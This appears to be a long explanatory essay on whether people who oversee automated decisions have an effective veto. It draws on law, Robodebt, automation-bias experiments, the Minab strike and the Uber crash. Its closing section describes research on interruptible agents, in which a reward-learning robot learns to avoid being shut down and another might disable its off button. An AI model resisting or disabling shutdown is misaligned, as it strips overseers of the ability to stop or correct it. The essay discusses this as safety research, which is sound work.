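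The red button beside an escalator is a simple case. It stops the whole machine at once, usually without making things worse, and anyone may press it in an emergency. The need for it can be obvious to anybody, as when a coat is caught in the steps. Even so, people can fail to use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, it was stopped within about two minutes.

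Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference, but they suggest a fifth question, whether people realise that they can stop the machine. Some of the riders in February may not have noticed the button. Any who noticed it and saw that the man was in danger had an effective veto even though they did not use it, and their failure to use it is a reason to blame them.

The caseworker at the benefits agency has the means and the authority to cancel a suspension, but suppose nobody has told her whether a claimant's word is enough to justify cancelling or whether she needs a letter from the former employer. Suppose also that the agency's rules give no weight to what the claimant knows about her own job until an official confirms it. The caseworker's veto may then be useless in the cases it is meant for.

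### Stops that do harm or stop too little

Pressing a stop button can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, a sudden halt can release heat and pressure that the running process controls, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, a train that stops in the wrong place endangers the one behind it.

Perez describes a case in which shutting down a machine led to a disaster. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, the pressure slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The firefighters had the authority and the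 means to stop the locomotive, but they did not know that it was helping to hold the train.

The more common difficulty with AI agents is that a stop affects only part of the system. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors they run on and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. If the company that uses the agent cuts off one tool, the program may try another. If the model's provider stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Both can happen even if the agent doesn't resist. A halt also can't recall a message the agent has sent or undo a payment it has made.

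An ordinary office system can have the same problem. Suppose the agency's software notifies the housing office as soon as the caseworker approves a suspension. The caseworker cancels the suspension on day three and the woman's benefit continues, but the housing office has already stopped the woman's rent support. The caseworker had an effective veto over the suspension but not over the notice. Saying that someone "can stop the decision" is therefore incomplete without specifying which of its effects she can stop.

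### Seventy-two seconds a file

Time is the easiest condition to measure. In a hypothetical case, software flags 400 claims a day and one caseworker has eight hours to review them, which leaves 72 seconds for each claim. A proper check means phoning the former employer and comparing dates, which takes 12 minutes, so she can check only 40 claims a day. Her veto is effective for at most a tenth of the claims, and for fewer if some employers don't answer.

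The seven days before each suspension becomes final do not help much. They let her choose when to look at a file, but another 400 arrive the next day. To check every file, the agency would need ten caseworkers, or software that flagged a tenth as many claims.

How many errors she catches depends heavily on which 40 files she chooses. Suppose 20 of the 400 suspensions are wrong. If she picks files at random, she will find two of the errors on an average day. But suppose 15 of the errors are among 60 files whose job records nobody has updated for three months. If she picks her 40 from those 60, she will find ten on average. Knowing where to look lets her veto five times as many wrong suspensions in the same eight hours.

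The example also shows how an agency can mislead people without saying anything false. It can tell each of the 400 claimants that an official had the power to examine their case and stop the suspension, because the caseworker could properly check any file she chose. But at least 360 of the files must go without a proper check, and a definition of custody that considers each decision separately will miss this limit. If one of the files she didn't properly check contains a wrongful suspension, then unless something should have led her to choose that file, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. The manager who set the workload bears more responsibility.

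### Skill and protection from penalty

Having time to intervene is of little use to someone who cannot interpret what she sees. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. The staff attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, but the cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. Perez uses the case to show that stopping a process depends on somebody recognising the signal. A caseworker who has seen a hundred harmless mismatches in the job records may likewise misread a serious one.

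People also need to be able to use a veto without suffering for it. London's railway byelaws impose a fine for setting off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", which deters pranks but protects passengers who have a good reason. A productivity target, however, can penalize careful checks whether or not they find an error. In the invented example, each proper check takes as long as ten files at the normal pace, so a caseworker with a daily target falls behind every time she does one. If her manager also counts cancelled suspensions as mistakes, she will have good reason to cancel as few as possible.

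California law lets any oil refinery employee recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of a unit can order one. California and Connecticut also forbid developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. These AI laws protect people who report a danger, not people who stop a decision, so they would not protect a caseworker whose manager thought she cancelled decisions too often.

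The power to reclaim a decision can become merely formal too. hn.cbp blames fading skills for this, but contracts and technology can have the same effect. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes public services that are legally free to leave a cloud provider but would have to rewrite their applications, move large amounts of data and retrain their staff. Regulators can be in a similar position if they have strong legal powers but too few qualified people to use them.

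### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law has had to decide how much a person must contribute to a decision before it no longer counts as automated. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

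An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

A rule that covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing would be easy to evade if any human signature were enough to exempt a decision. An organisation could pay one person to approve 400 files a day, or have one company calculate a score and another make the formal decision.

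The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a divided decision of this kind in a case usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details of the calculation secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

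The German court that referred the case saw that this argument would leave people like OQ without protection. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score. The lender could not explain it either, because it did not have that information.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm Noerr, the Court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the Court relied on the fact that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The bank still had a formal power to lend to OQ, but the Court gave more weight to how banks actually use the score. It placed the duties that come with a decision on the company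 that could explain it.

The ruling concerned two separate companies, but its reasoning clearly applies within a single office too. If a caseworker approves nearly every suspension the software proposes, that is only weak evidence that the software has already decided. Suppose one caseworker spends 12 minutes on each of 40 files and cancels one suspension, while another spends 72 seconds on each of 400 files and cancels ten. Both agree with the software 97.5 per cent of the time, but only the first has examined the cases. To tell them apart, the agency would have to look at how they work. It could, for example, include a few files that it knows to be wrong and see who catches them.

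### A stop button that the law does not yet require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess people for credit or public benefits. Developers must build these systems so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

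An agency needs both the power to override a single result and the power to stop the program. A caseworker can override the result if the software has misread one woman's record. But when the employment registry has changed its date format and the software is misreading thousands of records, cancelling suspensions one at a time would be impractical, so somebody has to stop the program.

Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers several of the conditions for an effective veto, but it does not mention time. An agency could train its caseworker well, give her full authority to cancel, and still send her 400 files a day. She might argue that "support" includes enough colleagues to do the work, and a court might agree.

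An organisation must also suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. Perez objects that the organisation has to judge this itself while depending on the developer for much of what it knows about the system. He also points out that no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls this the most significant change in the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. These are the current dates:

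| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
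| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Older systems in the private sector come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to provide the stop button. The benefits agency could wait until 2030, and if its software only applies a matching rule that engineers wrote by hand, the software may not count as AI under the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply because it covers automated processing of any kind, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place.

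### Seven instruments out of forty

Few laws besides the EU's AI Act require anyone to provide for stopping an AI system. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, to make stopping possible, or to obey an official who orders a stop. These are the AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content.

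Only the EU's Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for halting a system while it is running. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good reason not to. In Vietnam, developers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. The other four work less directly. California's law, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output.

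The count depends partly on what the survey included. Thirteen of the 40 documents are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. If we treat those as one, the count is seven out of 28. The 40 also include company policies and technical standards, which can hardly bind anyone as a statute does. Still, Perez found that none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

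The survey is less informative about the caseworker's veto. Perez was looking for ways to halt a system or service, and the GDPR is not on his list. He accepts that someone refused a loan wants the lender to reconsider the decision, not switch off the model. A country could protect its citizens well against individual decisions without having any law on stopping AI systems. Requiring a stop button on every system would not ensure that a wrongly suspended claimant had anyone to contact.

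### Veto and appeal

A veto prevents a decision from taking effect, whereas an appeal can only correct it afterwards. A review can be either, depending on whether it must finish before the decision takes effect. If the woman objects on day two and an official must answer before day seven, the official can veto the suspension. If the answer comes on day thirty, the official can only restore the payments.

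Article 22's right to contest a decision does not specify whether the challenge must be heard before the decision takes effect. Unless the organisation holds the decision back, the person can only appeal afterwards. Perez suggests that the law should sometimes require a delay before an instruction has an irreversible effect, so that an authorised person can intervene. A bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable. He would limit this to actions that could do enough harm to justify the delay, with exceptions where the delay itself would be dangerous. Benefit suspensions seem a good candidate, because a claimant could lose her home if her benefits were wrongly suspended, while an agency that waits would make only a few extra payments that it may not recover.

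A delay before a decision becomes final gives the official a veto, but not the claimant. Under Article 22, people have something like a veto when an organisation relies on their consent, because they can refuse it. Refusing blocks only the automated method, since a human may still turn them down. Other laws let people ask for a review. Once the EU's rules on high-risk systems apply, people will be able to request an explanation of the system's role in a decision. They may also complain to a regulator, which must take the complaint into account but need not act on it. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

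A full veto for the claimant would be hard to defend, because people who were not entitled to benefits could block every suspension. Railways use a compromise for a similar problem. On current trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where it is safe to stop. The agency could likewise let a claimant interrupt a suspension by objecting, which would pause the seven-day clock while an official decides whether to veto the suspension.

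This works only if somebody responds. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. Similarly, a claimant who hears nothing from the agency may stop waiting and borrow the rent money at a ruinous interest rate.

In the nineteenth century, train crews placed small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next train of an obstruction. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who set one off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a danger signal. The benefits agency treats silence as permission, since a suspension goes ahead unless somebody cancels it. The agency could adopt the railway's rule, so that a suspension would lapse if a claimant objected and nobody reviewed the case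 in time. It would then go on paying some people who were not entitled to the money, but the caseworker's lack of time would no longer count against claimants whose files she never reached.

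## What happens when people are asked to oversee automated decisions

Most policies on automated decisions assume that an official will read the file, notice any problems and reject the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made without a human, some stress that officials may disregard the software, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green compared them with research on how people use such software and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He thought the policies could also do harm, because human approval makes faulty software seem safe and lets agencies and their suppliers escape blame. He would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

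### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Besides surveying the law, Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and kept the 1,213 in which an AI system was central. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing halted the system. In 340 of the 972, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to order it or nobody had built the technology to do it.

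In the remaining 241 incidents, the system was stopped, usually by an institution. Companies withdrew products, regulators suspended permits and courts issued orders, while built-in technical cut-offs accounted for only 32 of the stops. Compared with the 340 cases in which people could have stopped the system but didn't, this suggests that people who can stop a harmful system do so about four times in ten. The true proportion may well be higher, because a stop that prevents all harm seldom makes the news and so seldom enters the database.

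The table shows what was missing in the 632 incidents where nobody could have stopped the system.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Perez's example of a legal gap is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing, although critics had documented errors and racial skew. No institution had the job of suspending it. But the judge in each case could give the score little weight. Perez's figures and his survey of laws both leave out vetoes over single decisions.

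Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding independently. They agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and judged the hardest cases himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five, so both models can make the same mistake. He classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can yet screen such content reliably. Giving that limitation more weight would move many incidents into the technical category.

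It is also not always clear what counts as a stop. A shopping mall withdrew its security robots days after one ran into a small child, and Perez codes this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests as a stop, although one of its cars had already killed a woman. He also lists Australia's Robodebt scheme as stopped by a court, but by then it had been running for more than four years and the government had already given up the method. The 80 per cent figure is good evidence that halting a system is unusual among reported harms, but weaker evidence about whether the halts came in time to help anyone.

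### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian program that looked for overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the program took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it equally among the fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported, or repay part of the benefit.

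Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. The program averages her income over the year to A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$1,000 as unreported in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded in 2023 that the program's results were often inaccurate and that averaging income in this way did not comply with social security law.

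Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, lists a "manual intervention process" as the scheme's first phase. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase that followed had "no meaningful human intervention" when the system calculated debts and notified people of them. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. If a proper check took 12 minutes, as in the benefits example, checking 20,000 notices would have taken 4,000 hours a week, the work of a hundred full-time officials.

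IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of the human element from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did". An official who phoned the student's employer would have learned that her job ended halfway through the year. But an official ordered to apply the averaging rule would have calculated the same wrong debt as the program. Human checking would have helped only if the checkers could question the rule as well as the arithmetic.

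Recipients could challenge the inference, but they needed payslips for the fortnights in question, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. Murray and colleagues conclude that many people had no practical way to contest their debts.

More senior people could have stopped the whole scheme. A Cabinet committee approved it in March 2015 from a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor advice that averaging was unlawful. In January 2017, after public criticism, the department paused the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it and decided that it was lawful, and the department restarted it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the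 proposal for Cabinet. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method were unlawful.

Robodebt could therefore be interrupted. The department did interrupt it, then restarted it after an investigation that officials had misled. Giving the Ombudsman the power to stop the scheme would have changed nothing while he believed it was lawful.

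The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found serious corrupt conduct by Wilson and Withnell. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister when the proposal went to Cabinet and later Prime Minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak to meet the criminal standard of proof. Investigators still named two people and said what each had done wrong, which counts against calling this an orphaned decision, as hn.cbp might.

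### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Robodebt's online phase had almost no reviewers. Experiments show what happens when reviewers are present and the software is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. They could override any suggestion by choosing a different category. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, and even the most experienced got only 46 per cent right.

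Training in using AI does not seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a chatbot's recommendations. The group given sound recommendations scored 85 per cent on average, while the group given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. The second group must have caught some of the errors or ignored the chatbot, since their scores fell by much less than the radiologists' did.

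The difficulty of overseeing automated decisions may have less to do with machines than with taking advice from any source. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that some of the difficulty would remain if a trusted colleague replaced the software, though it doesn't show that participants relied on either source to the right degree.

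A reviewer needs to catch errors without overruling advice that was right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. The number of recommendations someone overrides or approves is therefore a poor measure of how well they review.

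### When overriding works

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score that a program calculates for each one. For a time, the program miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores and found that the workers had been less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This was true even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the program's recommendation.

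The hotline workers did not know that the program was faulty, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a score that made no sense stood out. Dratsch's radiologists had only the scan to compare with the suggestion. This would explain much of the difference between the two results, although the hotline study compares real decisions after the event and cannot rule out other explanations. The benefits agency might therefore give the caseworker information that the matching program does not have, for example by having her call the claimant, before asking her whether the program is right.

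It may also matter when people see an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, such as having them make their own decision first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But participants liked them least, which may be one reason few products include them.

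Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Their *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025) reports that wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The pathologists still had time to examine every image, unlike the caseworker with 400 files a day.

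### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in September 2026. By then the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility and the Pentagon had not released its investigation, so the account relies on anonymous officials involved in the inquiry.

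Some facts do not depend on those officials. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017, and that it had a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff select and manage targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command responsible, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting shows an AI system deciding on the attack by itself.

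The rest of this account comes from the officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that the military's main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming first strike left little time to finalise targets, and Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. Some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence. A team that specialised in preventing civilian harm might have looked at the site, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and planners did not consult it.

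Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. Six months earlier, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They thought human analysts had missed changes that a computer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials told O'Connor (2026) that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

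Although their headlines conflict, these accounts all trace the strike to a record that people had failed to correct. It is still disputed whether Maven made the later reviewers less careful. The officials who say it did saw the evidence and make a specific claim, but they belong to the organisation under investigation and may prefer to share the blame with a supplier. Palantir has its own reasons to reject the claim. Outsiders cannot settle the matter until the Pentagon publishes its report.

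On either account, having many people who could have said no did little to help. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all handle a target before a strike, but any of them who relied on the outdated record would probably have repeated its mistake. If staff were also counting on Maven to catch old intelligence, while Palantir, its maker, considered that the government's job, then nobody checked for it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

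A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and had chosen targets beforehand, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. No public account gives the time spent reviewing the Minab site. United Nations investigators nevertheless concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Their report is not binding, and it concerns the state's responsibility without determining which of the many people in the process should answer for the attack on the school.

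### Do unused skills fade?

hn.cbp argues that people who delegate a task for long enough lose the ability to take it back. The best-known test of this idea comes from four medical centres in Poland, where doctors began using AI in late 2021 to help them find polyps during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the results as *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

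If AI caused the fall, then about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would once have found. But the study compared two periods rather than running an experiment, and other things changed between them. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more adenomas because they were tired or hurried.

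Another figure from the study supports this doubt. When the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. In trials elsewhere, AI has usually raised the rate. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh AI's help, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, lowered the rate whether or not doctors used AI.

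The study is also an imperfect test of hn.cbp's claim. The doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, so they had hardly stopped practising. If AI did affect them, it may have changed how they searched the screen rather than what they could do, and such a habit might be easy to correct. Nobody measured whether the doctors recovered when they worked without AI for longer. The result gives hospitals a good reason to keep checking their doctors' unaided performance, but it is not evidence that delegation is irreversible.

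### One operator and a test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events to a fraction of a second.

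The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as something else, and each time it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second at that point, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

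The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez was trained, had a working brake, and could have seen Herzberg under the street lights. She had an effective veto for most of the approach but had lost it by the time she looked up. Her responsibility for the death therefore comes from her decision to look away. The NTSB said she was streaming a video on her own phone, but her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on the other one.

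Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* quotes the prosecutor telling the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

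According to the NTSB, Uber's operators had to watch both the road and the software, keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car to share this work. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. On an earlier pass along the same road that evening, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

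Uber should have expected something like this. According to the NTSB, research from aviation, shipping and industry consistently shows that people are very poor at watching for the failures of an automated system, and that they get worse as the system fails less often. Visual Expert, a consultancy's website, calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted this research and still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, listing Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Under its rules, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, but a "probable cause" is easy to read as a verdict.

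When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. Uber's managers could reasonably have made the operator's veto more dependable earlier. None of this excuses Vasquez, who broke a rule against using phones while driving, but it is hard to see why only she should have faced a criminal charge.

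### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for people who work closely with automated systems and take the blame when those systems fail, which protects the technology and its owners. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Public accounts of both accidents centred on human error, though confusing instruments and automation had contributed to the errors.

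The idea only partly fits Vasquez. Elish is mainly concerned with people who are blamed for something they had limited control over, and Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death. But the term does describe how the blame was divided, since it stopped at the person nearest the machine. Robodebt had almost nobody in that position, and its recipients bore the consequences of the errors instead, until a court case and an inquiry directed attention to senior officials and ministers.

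Experiments suggest that ordinary observers help to create crumple zones. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of fatal accidents in cars in which a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, as in Tempe, they reduced the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore do too little to make manufacturers fix faulty systems.

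The humans in these stories had arguably done something wrong. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), by Niek Beckers and colleagues, tested a case where that is harder to argue. Participants read about cars that failed suddenly and left the driver little chance to take over. They recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. They seem to have treated a formal veto as an effective one. They may also have blamed drivers for choosing to rely on such a car at all, which would be a form of tracing, but a harsh judgment on someone using a product as its maker intended.

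Observers are also hard on people who overrule a machine that turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist being sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient when an AI had missed it too, compared with 73 per cent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent.

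This makes some sense, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had an extra chance to avoid the mistake. But it gives her a reason to accept the software's warnings even when she thinks they are wrong. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient usually has another scan or an unnecessary biopsy, but if she wrongly overrides a warning, she may be sued.

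## Machines that are subject to a human veto

Legislators who require a stop button assume that the machine will stop when somebody presses it. Researchers who design artificial agents, programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, do not make this assumption. They want agents to be interruptible, meaning that they neither resist interruption nor seek it. An agent that resisted could leave its supervisor with a veto in name only, and one that sought interruption would keep stopping when people needed it to work.

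### Learning as if nobody will interfere

Many agents learn by trial and error, repeating whatever earns them a numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, show how interruptions can distort this process. Their warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable the button used to shut it down.

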